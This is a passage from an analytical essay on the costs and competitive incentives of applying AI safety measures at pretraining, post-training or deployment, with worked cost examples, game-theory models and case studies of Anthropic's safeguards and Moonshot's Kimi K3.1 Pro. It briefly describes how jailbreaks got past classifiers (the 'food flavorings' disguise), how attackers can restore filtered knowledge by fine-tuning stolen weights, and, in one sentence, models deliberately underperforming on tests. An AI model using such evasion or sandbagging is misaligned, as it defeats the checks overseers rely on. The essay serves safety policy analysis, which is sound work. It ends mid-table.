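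If the developer finds a serious mistake in the pretraining data after the model is finished, training it again costs another $140 million, 100 times the cost of the 1% measure. The 117-day delay matters at least as much. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, that delay is equivalent to a slowdown factor of about 1.8, while the extra 1% of compute is equivalent to a delay of two days.

A mistake made later costs less to correct because the developer can restart from a saved copy of the model and repeat only the stages that came after that copy. The table divides the $140 million among the stages in the same proportions as Olmo 3's final runs.

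| Where the mistake is | What the developer runs again | Cost | Time on 25,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining corpus | Everything | $140 million | 117 days |
| Midtraining corpus | Midtraining and post-training | $19 million | 16 days |
| Fine-tuning examples | All of post-training | $13 million | 11 days |
| Reinforcement learning rewards | Reinforcement learning | $11 million | 9 days |

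The advantage of acting late depends on how much reinforcement learning a developer does. If reinforcement learning took half of all the compute, repeating post-training would cost at least $70 million, and correcting a pretraining mistake would cost only about twice as much. But a developer can often avoid repeating all of post-training by adding a short round of safety fine-tuning at the end.

Even a small chance of a full retrain can add more to the expected cost of an early safety measure than the measure costs directly. If a filter adds 1% to the compute and has a 3% chance of forcing the developer to start again, the extra compute costs $1.4 million and the risk of a retrain adds an expected $4.2 million. In practice, most developers would release a modestly weaker model rather than start again, and would lose sales until its successor was ready.

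Filtering out too much text is easier to correct than filtering out too little, because the developer can later train the model on what was removed. If that text was 8% of the corpus, as with the stronger filter in *Deep Ignorance*, one pass over it would cost about $10 million in this example, and repeating post-training would cost another $13 million. When a filter removes too little, the model learns the dangerous knowledge, and existing unlearning methods don't reliably remove it. The developer must then retrain on cleaner data or rely on deployment safeguards. A developer who is unsure where to set the threshold therefore has some reason to choose the stricter setting and keep the removed text.

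### Deciding from small trial runs

Developers can lower the risk of a mistake by testing a measure on small models first, but the published trials are tiny compared with a commercial run. The largest model in Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* had 1.8 billion parameters. Assuming the usual compute-optimal ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, training it took roughly 4 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1/250,000 of the run in this example. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, so a filter's effects can change a great deal over that range.

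Kaplan writes that pretraining loss can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a series of small runs should give some warning of a general loss of ability. The runs are much less useful for predicting how the finished model will behave after reinforcement learning.

A filter also doesn't select exactly the text a developer wants to remove. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier picks out text about medicine, whereas the target is any text that makes a model better at medicine. Some text does so without containing medical knowledge. Developers can't be sure how much this difference matters for a particular subject until they have a model capable enough to test.

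A mistake could cost enough to justify fairly expensive trials. A trial at 1% of full scale costs $1.4 million and is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a full retrain by more than one percentage point. Developers can also copy the model partway through pretraining, give the copy quick post-training and test it. Abandoning a bad run after a fifth of pretraining would limit the loss to about $24 million, but a copy taken that early may be too weak to reveal the problem.

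Acting near the end of pretraining avoids much of this risk, which makes adding alignment documents late, as Tice and colleagues tested, more appealing. Filtering can't be delayed in the same way, because a model trained on the dangerous text for most of pretraining has already learned from it.

### Repairs after release

A developer can quickly change a safety measure added late, as Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5 shows. The company launched the model on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that sent queries on some subjects to a weaker model. To release the model quickly, it chose cautious settings that it expected would block some harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

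Attackers soon found a way around the safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model was available again by 1 July, with a new classifier that blocked the attackers' technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier could also block harmless requests, according to *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026). Retraining the model in the worked example would have taken more than five times as long as the 22 days from launch to 1 July.

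Anthropic next loosened its restrictions on biology questions. At launch, it had blocked almost all of them, and some users' sessions stopped mid-task. Over several weeks, the company rewrote its classifier's rules for what to allow. By August, biology questions were going to the weaker model about 85% less often, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Questions about interpreting lab results or understanding symptoms got through much more often, while Anthropic continued to restrict dual-use work in virology and toxicology.

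A developer who doesn't yet know how people will use a model benefits from being able to start with strict safeguards and loosen them later. Loosening a pretraining filter requires more training. But Anthropic needed the July repair because its first safeguards had failed, and a new classifier can't take back anything an attacker has already obtained. Quick repairs are therefore most useful when early failures do limited harm. If one leak could help someone build a biological weapon, an effective measure that is hard to undo may be the better choice.

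### One base, many models

Developers usually build several products on one pretrained base, and this spreads the fixed cost of an early measure. Suppose the measure costs *E* once and reduces the cost of safety training for each derived model from *s* to *r*. The early measure saves money when the number of models, *n*, satisfies

$$n > \frac{E}{s-r}$$

If *E* is $1.4 million, *s* is $500,000 and *r* is $200,000, the developer breaks even at five models. The values of *s* and *r* are invented.

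Little is publicly known about how often frontier developers reuse a base model. Nesov infers from the published loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic probably keep training the same base model and release improved versions along the way. He guesses that Fable 5.2, released in November, is Fable 5 with more pretraining. If so, a decision about the corpus made before June still affected its developer's best public model five months later.

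Reusing a base model spreads the compute and staff costs of a pretraining safety measure, but any loss of ability carries over to every derived model, whether or not that model needs the protection. Filtering biology out of the pretraining data might make no difference to a coding assistant's work but make a drug discovery model useless. With a post-training measure, the developer can restrict one product heavily and another lightly. Pretraining measures therefore suit a base model whose products all need the same protection, and become less attractive as the products' uses diverge.

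### Safeguards that add a cost to every query

Classifiers that run outside the model don't require a large commitment at training time, but they use compute whenever someone uses the model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example. The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the first version's extra compute and needless refusals made it less practical to deploy.

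The new version lowered both overheads. The old system checked a user's message and the model's answer separately, so an attacker could hide a dangerous request by having the model call chemicals "food flavorings". The researchers first switched to a classifier that read both together, which halved successful attacks but needed 50% more compute. They then added a first check that uses little compute and sends only suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier. This check is a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to internal activity the model has already computed while answering.

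*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the full system uses one-fortieth of the compute of the classifier that ran on every exchange. If the second check takes as much compute per exchange as that classifier, it can run on at most one exchange in 40.

The table applies Anthropic's figures to a model whose developer spends $420 million running it over its lifetime, three times its training bill.

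| Version | Extra compute | Lifetime cost | Harmless queries refused, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 23.7% | $100 million | 3,800 |
| New | About 1% | $4 million | 500 |

At the old overhead, a developer could save a lot by replacing the classifiers with a pretraining measure that took 1% more compute. At the new overhead, the saving is under $3 million, before counting any loss of ability or the risk of a retrain. The cost of running the classifiers also depends on use, so the developer pays little if few people use the model, but it pays for the pretraining measure before anyone does. The comparison assumes that both measures reach the same safety target, which nobody has tested.

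Anthropic measured the 1% overhead on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0 and the refusal rate over one month on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models are much older than Fable 5.2, so the low refusal rate may not apply to it. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in up to 5% of sessions at launch, 100 times the 0.05% of harmless queries that the new classifiers refused. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many queries and some of the blocks were correct. But they suggest that developers may set safeguards much more strictly as models become more dangerous, and refusals of harmless queries can then matter far more than the extra compute.

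In human testing, attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts against the new system. They found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak, which is a single strategy that works across many dangerous questions. These results predate Fable 5, and the weakness found in its safeguards after launch is a reason to budget for repairing safeguards as well as running them.

### Two ways to serve ordinary users and specialists

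A vaccine researcher may need knowledge that a developer would rather keep from the general public. Kyle O'Brien, replying to Jerry Wei, proposed a branching plan that could meet both needs. The developer pretrains and midtrains one model on filtered data, then makes two copies. The first copy goes through ordinary post-training and becomes the public model. The second continues pretraining on the removed text and any other sensitive material the specialists need, then goes through its own post-training and is available only to registered users.

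In the worked example, the second copy would cost about $23 million, made up of $10 million to train on the missing 8% of the corpus and $13 million for post-training. This would take about 19 days on the same 25,000 chips. That is far less than pretraining a separate specialist model from scratch. The developer would also have to test and run two models.

The filter's design affects how much training text it takes to restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on medical papers until the models predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. This simulated an attack, but a developer creating a specialist branch would do much the same thing. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much medical text as a model that had been through unlearning, while the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much. A developer,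 or an attacker with the weights, would therefore need almost nine times as much text to restore the knowledge after token removal as after document filtering.

Larger models needed less retraining relative to their pretraining compute. At larger scales, a specialist branch could therefore take proportionally less compute to produce, but the filtering might also be easier for an attacker to undo. The test measured only how well the models predicted text, so it doesn't show whether a restored model would be as useful to a scientist as one trained on the material from the start.

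Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on one underlying model. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.2 has more permissive safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

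| | Branch after filtering | One model with two sets of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training for the specialist version | About $23 million in the worked example | None |
| Changing what the public version may discuss | More training | New classifier rules |
| An attacker gets past the public version's safeguards | The model lacks most of the removed knowledge | The model has all of it |
| An attacker steals the public version's weights | The attacker must retrain the model to restore the knowledge | The attacker has the specialist model too |

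Access to the specialist version can save experts a lot of time. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a test in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on a problem involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants, 13 said they couldn't have finished within the 16-hour limit without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, though no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If a developer offered only a filtered model, or took months to approve a laboratory, scientists would still lose some of this help, and general benchmarks would not show the loss.

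For a company that keeps its weights private, Anthropic's arrangement is cheaper and much easier to adjust. Branching offers more protection when the public model's safeguards fail, but less so if the model can look up what it never learned, as Wei noted in objecting to filtering. The extra $23 million is small compared with a training cost of $140 million, so the choice depends mainly on how much useful science the public model would lose and how much the filter would hinder an attacker with search tools.

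Selective gradient masking, the method that Shilov and colleagues tested, could produce both versions from a single pretraining run. The developer would keep the reserved part of the network for specialists and set it to zero for everyone else. The measured 6% compute penalty would add about $7 million to the pretraining bill in the worked example, less than the $10 million needed to train the missing text back in. But the 6% figure comes from a very small model, and a developer would have to commit to the method before pretraining began.

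## Whether competing developers would accept a tax at pretraining

A developer that accepts an alignment tax competes with rivals selling similar models, some of whom may accept none. Developers could probably accept a small tax at pretraining despite this competition, because losing 10% of effective compute delays a firm by less than three weeks. A firm that accepts a larger tax is betting on what its rivals will do, months before it can see their models. The clearest recent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot removed hacking material from the later stages of training, but the model still matched a leading closed model from five months earlier at attacking computer networks.

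### What one firm weighs

Suppose a safety measure costs a firm *T* in lost sales and market position. It lowers the chance of a serious incident from *p* to *p*′, and an incident would cost the firm *D* in damages, fines, tighter regulation and lost customers. A firm that cares only about profit accepts the measure when

$$T < (p - p')\,D$$

If the measure lowers the chance of a $20 billion incident by one percentage point, the firm should pay up to $200 million for it, which is more than the $140 million cost of the whole training run in the earlier worked example.

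*D* is usually much smaller than the harm to society. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that customers, liability law and regulation normally push companies towards safe products, but that all three are weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could pay. If the incident in the example did $200 billion of damage, preventing it would be worth $2 billion to society, but the firm would still pay no more than $200 million.

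The gap between the benefit to the public and the benefit to customers is probably widest for filtering. Few customers gain anything when a developer removes knowledge of biological weapons, because this mostly protects other people. Customers do want an agent that won't deceive them, so a measure that improved behaviour could recover some of its cost through sales.

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, treat firms as pure profit-seekers to study a bad case, though they say they don't find that assumption plausible. They argue that drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market first, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure already make them bear much of the cost of their failures.

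### Two firms that would each pay if the other did

Whether filtering pretraining data is worth the lost capability can depend on what rival developers do. An attacker who wants dangerous knowledge can use whichever model still has it, so one firm's filter may achieve little while another firm sells an unfiltered model.

In this invented example, two firms each earn $10 billion a year. Filtering pretraining data costs a firm $1 billion, and a firm that filters alone also loses $2 billion in sales to its rival. If either firm doesn't filter, each expects to lose $4 billion from the aftermath of misuse, such as harsh new rules for the whole industry. The table shows what each firm earns, in billions of dollars.

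| | Firm B filters | Firm B doesn't filter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A filters | A: 9, B: 9 | A: 3, B: 8 |
| Firm A doesn't filter | A: 8, B: 3 | A: 6, B: 6 |

If B filters, A earns 9 by filtering and 8 by not filtering, so A filters too. If B doesn't filter, A earns 3 by filtering and 6 by not filtering, so A doesn't filter either. Both firms would be better off if both filtered than if neither did, but neither will filter alone.

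What A does therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to filter. Write *t* for the cost of the filter, *m* for the sales that move and *h* for the shared loss from misuse. A should filter when its confidence in B is greater than

$$\frac{t+m}{h} = \frac{1+2}{4} = 75\%$$

If the filter's cost and the lost sales were both a tenth as large, 7.5% would be enough, so firms would need very little trust to accept a small tax. If $4 billion in sales moved instead of $2 billion, the fraction would be above 1 and no amount of trust would be enough, because a firm would earn more by leaving its model unfiltered whatever its rival did.

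Askell and colleagues derive five conditions that favour cooperation from a general table of this kind. Firms are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, when they gain more from mutual cooperation, and when a firm that cooperates alone loses less. Cooperation is also more likely when a firm that exploits a cooperative rival gains less, and when everyone loses more if nobody cooperates. Policy can change several of these conditions at once. In the example, a $2 billion fine for selling an unfiltered model would lower the confidence a firm needs in its rival from 75% to 25%, and a fine of more than $3 billion would make filtering the better choice even for a firm with no trust in its rival.

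### A race for a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a harsher kind of competition, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so each unit of safety offsets a unit of capability. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

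A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team wins safely, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity and ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now has an extra chance ε of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

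$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, they settle on *s* = 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster.

The paper also solves the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster under the paper's formulas when μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
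|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and having fewer teams usually does too. The danger is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut safety.

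When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a larger lead allows more safety. Similarly, a developer could accept a 19-day delay and still finish first if it were two months ahead of its nearest rival, but not if it were only one week ahead.

In the model, the amount of safety that teams choose also depends on the size of the tax. If a unit of safety uses up *k* units of capability instead of one, the same cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by *k*ε/μ, and the safety level with no information becomes μ/(*ken*). Halving *k* therefore doubles the safety that teams choose, until they reach complete safety. If acting in pretraining achieves the same result with less loss of capability, teams should choose more safety in total, as well as giving up less capability for each unit of it.

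Armstrong and colleagues assume one winner, one decision about safety and no second chance, so the percentages in the table are not forecasts. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a race with no finish, in which firms keep competing to stay ahead. They add that followers can have advantages, such as copying the leader's research and learning how regulators will react. Several developers now sell competing models, and a firm that comes second still has customers. The real incentive to cut safety is therefore weaker than in Armstrong and colleagues' model, unless one company's lead becomes decisive.

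### How timing changes the gamble

A developer can drop a post-training safety measure soon after it learns that its rivals haven't adopted one. Dropping a pretraining measure takes longer, so it is riskier to be the only developer that accepts the loss in capability.

The two-firm example can show by how much. Suppose that when one firm filters and the other doesn't, the firm that filters eventually notices and stops, after which both earn at the rate of $6 billion a year. If the mismatch lasts for a fraction φ of the year, the firm that paid alone earns 6 − 3φ and its rival earns 6 + 2φ. The confidence each firm needs before it will pay is then

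$$\frac{3\varphi}{3+\varphi}$$

A firm needs at least 8% confidence if it can withdraw the measure after one month, and at least 43% if it has to wait six months for its next base model.

Filtering is a partial exception, because a developer can later train the model on the missing text. In the earlier worked example, that took about 19 days, including new post-training. The effects of documents mixed in throughout pretraining are harder to remove. If the documents weaken the model, the developer must go back to a copy saved before they were added, or accept the weakness until the next model.

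A safety measure applied during pretraining affects every product built on the base model, so a firm can't drop it in one market where a rival is strong and keep it in the others.

One advantage of slow reversal is that once two firms have both filtered their pretraining data, neither can secretly go back overnight. An agreement would therefore be fairly stable for as long as the base models last, and the firms would need to trust each other mostly at the beginning.

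Customers are also less likely to notice a tax at pretraining. They notice at once when a model refuses a reasonable request, as some Fable 5 users did, and competitors can advertise that their models don't. A model trained on filtered data answers nearly everything, but gives poor answers in a few subjects that most people never ask about. That should mean fewer lost sales. If $0.5 billion in sales moved in the original two-firm example, instead of $2 billion, the confidence needed would fall from 75% to 37.5%. However, scientists who work in the filtered subject would notice, and they may be valuable customers.

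### What a short delay does to a product

A 10% slowdown in effective compute is equivalent to a delay of about 19 days if algorithms improve sixfold a year. How much that matters depends on how quickly models improve. METR measures progress by *time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR found that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A firm that is *t* months late therefore has this fraction of its rival's horizon on any given day:

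$$2^{-t/3.6}$$

For a delay of 19 days (0.64 months), the fraction is 0.88, so the late firm's horizon is about 12% shorter than its rival's. The table starts from a rival's horizon of 27 hours, the highest that METR reported for public models on its newer tasks.

| Extra compute needed | Delay | Horizon of the late firm | Shorter by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 26.7 hours | 1.3% |
| 5% | 10 days | 25.4 hours | 6% |
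| 10% | 19 days | 23.9 hours | 12% |
| 100% | 4.6 months | 11.0 hours | 59% |

Few buyers would switch suppliers over the difference between a time horizon of 27 hours and one of 24. Ordinary release schedules create much larger gaps. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. At METR's rate, the leading horizon grows by a factor of 2.6 in five months, so a five-month-old model has a horizon about 60% shorter than the newest one. A tax that doubled the compute needed would keep a firm's models that far behind permanently.

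The delay may be even shorter than in the table. If algorithms now improve twice as fast as the sixfold rate implies, a 10% tax delays a developer by about ten days and shortens the horizon by 6%. But developers use their own models to do AI research, so a firm with a weaker model might improve more slowly, and the gap could grow instead of staying at 12%.

### Checking what a rival has done

Competing developers need to trust each other to cooperate, which is hard when they can't check whether a rival has kept its word. Anyone with an account can test a chatbot's refusals, but pretraining corpora are usually secret. Even if a company opened its corpus to an inspector, the inspector would need records from the training run to be sure that the model was trained only on that corpus.

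Testing a finished model gives some evidence of whether its developer filtered the pretraining data. A model that doesn't answer questions about virology may never have learned the subject, or it may have learned it and then been trained not to answer. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model could tell these apart by measuring how quickly the knowledge returns. Shilov and colleagues' unlearned model, for example, needed far less retraining to catch up on biology than their filtered one. But the evaluator would have no unfiltered copy of the model for comparison, so light filtering could be hard to distinguish from none.

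Alignment documents would be even harder to detect. OpenAI found that models trained on documents about good and bad AI behaviour scored about the same on its agentic tests, so an outsider running such tests probably couldn't tell whether a rival had used the documents.

A developer therefore takes on the risk of an early measure but gets little of the trust that a visible commitment would earn. Askell and colleagues argue that firms can encourage cooperation by being open about their intentions and actions. In the race model, though, information about capability increases the danger, and a detailed report on a filter would reveal some of that information along with the developer's intentions and actions. A company could reduce this conflict between openness and safety by letting an independent auditor compare filtered and unfiltered models and publish only the size of the difference.

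Firms could also agree on results instead of methods. For example, they might agree that no model with public weights should exceed a certain score on a test of cyberattack ability, even after fine-tuning. Nobody would need to see the training data, and each developer could choose which stage of training to act at. But the agreement would be only as reliable as the test, and developers would have to prevent models from deliberately underperforming on it.

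### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released its earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. The British and American government institutes that test AI models jointly evaluated its hacking ability and found it well behind the leading closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 did not take full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the most capable American models succeeded in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

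K3.1 Pro followed in October. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that as Moonshot scaled up that training, the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although hacking was not the aim. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general midtraining data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both before the open-weight release and kept the general coding tasks.

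Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
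| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it reversed only a sixth of the 57-point gain from the extra training. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the released model would need four or five attempts to match the other version's score with three. Real tasks differ, and the model may fail some however often it tries, but an attacker with a computer can usually run it again.

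These figures show the safety gain, but the tax depends on how much general coding ability the model lost through the removal. Moonshot AI reports that K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on the company's own test of long coding projects, up from 55.95% for K3. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, between GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. These scores compare the model with its predecessor and its rivals, so they include all the benefits of extra training. Maier compares it with the unfiltered version only on exploits. On Moonshot's test, the tax would be nearly two points if the unfiltered version scored 63%, and zero if it scored 61%.

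The scores do show that any loss was small enough for Moonshot to stay competitive. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it acted because it did not want its open weights to be better at hacking than every existing model. Maier reports that Moonshot said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The company also argued that open models help defenders, for example by checking old software that nobody else reviews.

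That standard rises as competitors' models improve. When a closed model gets better at hacking, Moonshot can release its own improved model about three months later. The tax is only the capability that would have put the company ahead of everyone else, so the promise is much easier for a competitor to keep than a fixed limit.

Moonshot released the weights in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested the model on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it is the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, and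 it concludes that the gap has broadly held. The removal may have kept the gap from shrinking, but a model that is very capable at hacking is still available for download.

Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from the existing K3, so it removed data only from later training and left the main pretraining run unchanged. OpenAI expected developers to prefer midtraining for alignment documents too, because they can test the risks more easily there than in pretraining. The disadvantage of removing data this late is that the base model may already have learned a good deal about hacking from ordinary web pages and code.

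### What other developers disclose

Moonshot's comparison is unusual. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed some filtering, but neither disclosure shows how the filtering affected a leading commercial model. Moonshot has now supplied at least one of the details that O'Brien and colleagues found missing from such disclosures, namely the effect on dangerous capability.

Jerry Wei didn't mention competitors when he publicly explained why Anthropic decided against broad filtering, and the objections he gave would apply even to a company with no rivals. But a public statement may not include every commercial reason.

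Developers have little incentive to publish more, because they would get bad publicity among scientists if a filter removed a lot of useful knowledge, and among everyone else if it barely worked. Maier suggests asking other developers to report the same with-and-without comparison. If all of them did, none would suffer for being the only one to admit a loss.

### How large a tax competition allows

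The pessimistic view is that competition rules out all but a negligible tax. The race model supports this view when the prize is large and rivals are close. It also fits with Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause even if competitors continued, since Anthropic was founded with safety as its central purpose. Critics cited that decision in a November statement that called the company unsafe, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

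A pause has no fixed length, so it can become an extremely large tax. Developers have accepted smaller but still substantial taxes. Anthropic accepted them with its first Constitutional Classifiers, which took a lot of extra compute, and with Fable 5's strict launch safeguards. It was able to improve both after release. The evidence fits the narrower claim that firms avoid taxes that are both large and hard to reverse.

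By that standard, competition shouldn't prevent narrow filtering. If the 1% slowdown that Roland and colleagues measured on general text held for a large model, its horizon would be only 1.3% shorter. The larger obstacles are that filtering removes legitimate knowledge of the filtered subject and may no longer protect anyone once models can search the web. A competitive firm would be less willing to add alignment documents throughout pretraining, because the measured loss could be equivalent to several months and the benefit may disappear in realistic tests.

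More hopefully, fear of misuse may make some taxes worth accepting even if competitors don't accept them, especially for open-weight developers. A company that publishes its weights can't repair the safeguards later, so it has to build in any protection before release. It may also face more pressure from governments. AsiaOne reports that about a week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict tools that find software flaws. There is no evidence that the draft caused Moonshot's decision, but it raises the expected penalty for releasing a model that is too good at hacking.

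Moonshot's case only partly supports this view. The company gave up some capability without any rival promising to do the same, but it stopped at 81% and chose a standard that kept it close to the leaders. Fear of misuse seems strong enough to make a company accept a modest tax in one subject. Anthropic's withdrawal suggests that it isn't strong enough to make a company stop while its rivals carry on.

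### Common rules

If every firm must pay the same tax, none can win customers by avoiding it. In the two-firm example, a rule that bound both would leave each with $9 billion instead of $6 billion, and neither would need to trust the other to pay. The tax would still cost each firm $1 billion, so they might argue about how strict the rule should be.

The White House accord of September 2026 is the closest thing American developers have to common rules. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety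 pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that it also includes protections against AI systems gaining access they shouldn't have, and a planned 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

None of these terms covers training data, so a company that filters nothing can meet them all, and the accord doesn't spread a pretraining tax evenly among competitors. Its audits could still help, because an outside auditor with access to training records could confirm that a company had filtered its data as it said. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the six companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could require companies to record what they filter and test the effect, which would make later agreements easier to check.

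Voluntary schemes have had mixed results in other industries. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme run by American chemical companies, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real penalties. The new AI board might have a similar effect if it could penalise companies that break their promises.

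Filtering depends more on every developer taking part than alignment training does. If five of six firms train their models to behave better, those five models should cause fewer accidents, whatever the sixth firm does. But if five filter out hacking knowledge and the sixth publishes an unfiltered model, attackers can use that one. The five would lose capability and perhaps customers, with little reduction in misuse. Moonshot is outside the American accord, and its model is already free to download, so a common rule on dangerous knowledge would have to include Chinese open-weight developers. China's draft export controls could partly achieve this if the final version applies to published weights.

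## How to choose the stage for a particular deployment

Developers have no common rule for choosing the stage at which to act, so each has to decide for its own product. The answers to six questions settle most of the choice. For a model that stays on the company's own servers, they usually favour post-training and deployment safeguards. The case for filtering the training data before pretraining is strongest when the danger comes from what the model knows and anyone will be able to download it.

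### Six questions in order

A developer should first consider the kind of danger, whether the weights will be released, and whether the model will use tools, because each of these can rule out a safety measure. The developer can then compare how much the remaining measures reduce capability.

1. Is the danger a matter of knowledge or of disposition? One test is whether the model would be safe if it forgot a single subject. A model that knew no virology would be little help in designing a virus, but an agent needs no special facts to lie about its work. Filtering has worked well on knowledge and poorly on behaviour.
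2. Will the developer release the weights? If so, users can switch off classifiers and train away refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies. Filtering has resisted retraining far better than any late measure tested against it.
3. Will the model have search and tools? A filtered model can use dangerous material that it finds, so a filter alone protects a searching model much less.
4. Which users need the knowledge at risk? If hardly anyone does, removing it sacrifices little. If scientists or security engineers do, the developer needs a way to serve them separately.
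5. How much safety does the product need? The developer should fix the target, including the attacks the model must withstand, before comparing taxes.
6. How soon must the measure be changeable? A company can rewrite a classifier's rules in weeks, but a decision about the corpus lasts as long as the base model.

### When a saving is large enough to matter

If more than one measure can reach the target, the developer compares the total capability loss from each pipeline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that post-training alone lowers capability by 3.0 points. An early measure lowers it by 1.9 points but reduces the loss from post-training to 0.8, for a total of 2.7 points, which is 0.3 less than with post-training alone.

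That 0.3-point saving could easily be noise if repeated runs differ by 0.5 points. Taking 0.5 as the standard deviation, the difference between one run of each pipeline has a standard error of about 0.7. Even if the pipelines were equally good, the early one would appear to win by 0.3 points or more about a third of the time. It would take about 23 runs of each pipeline to make the standard error half the size of the saving. No developer would pay for that many runs, so the sensible choice is post-training alone, because it is easier to correct.

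A different safety target can change the answer, as these invented figures show.

| Safety target | Post-training alone | Early measure plus post-training | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.0 | 1.9 + 0.8 = 2.7 | 0.3 |
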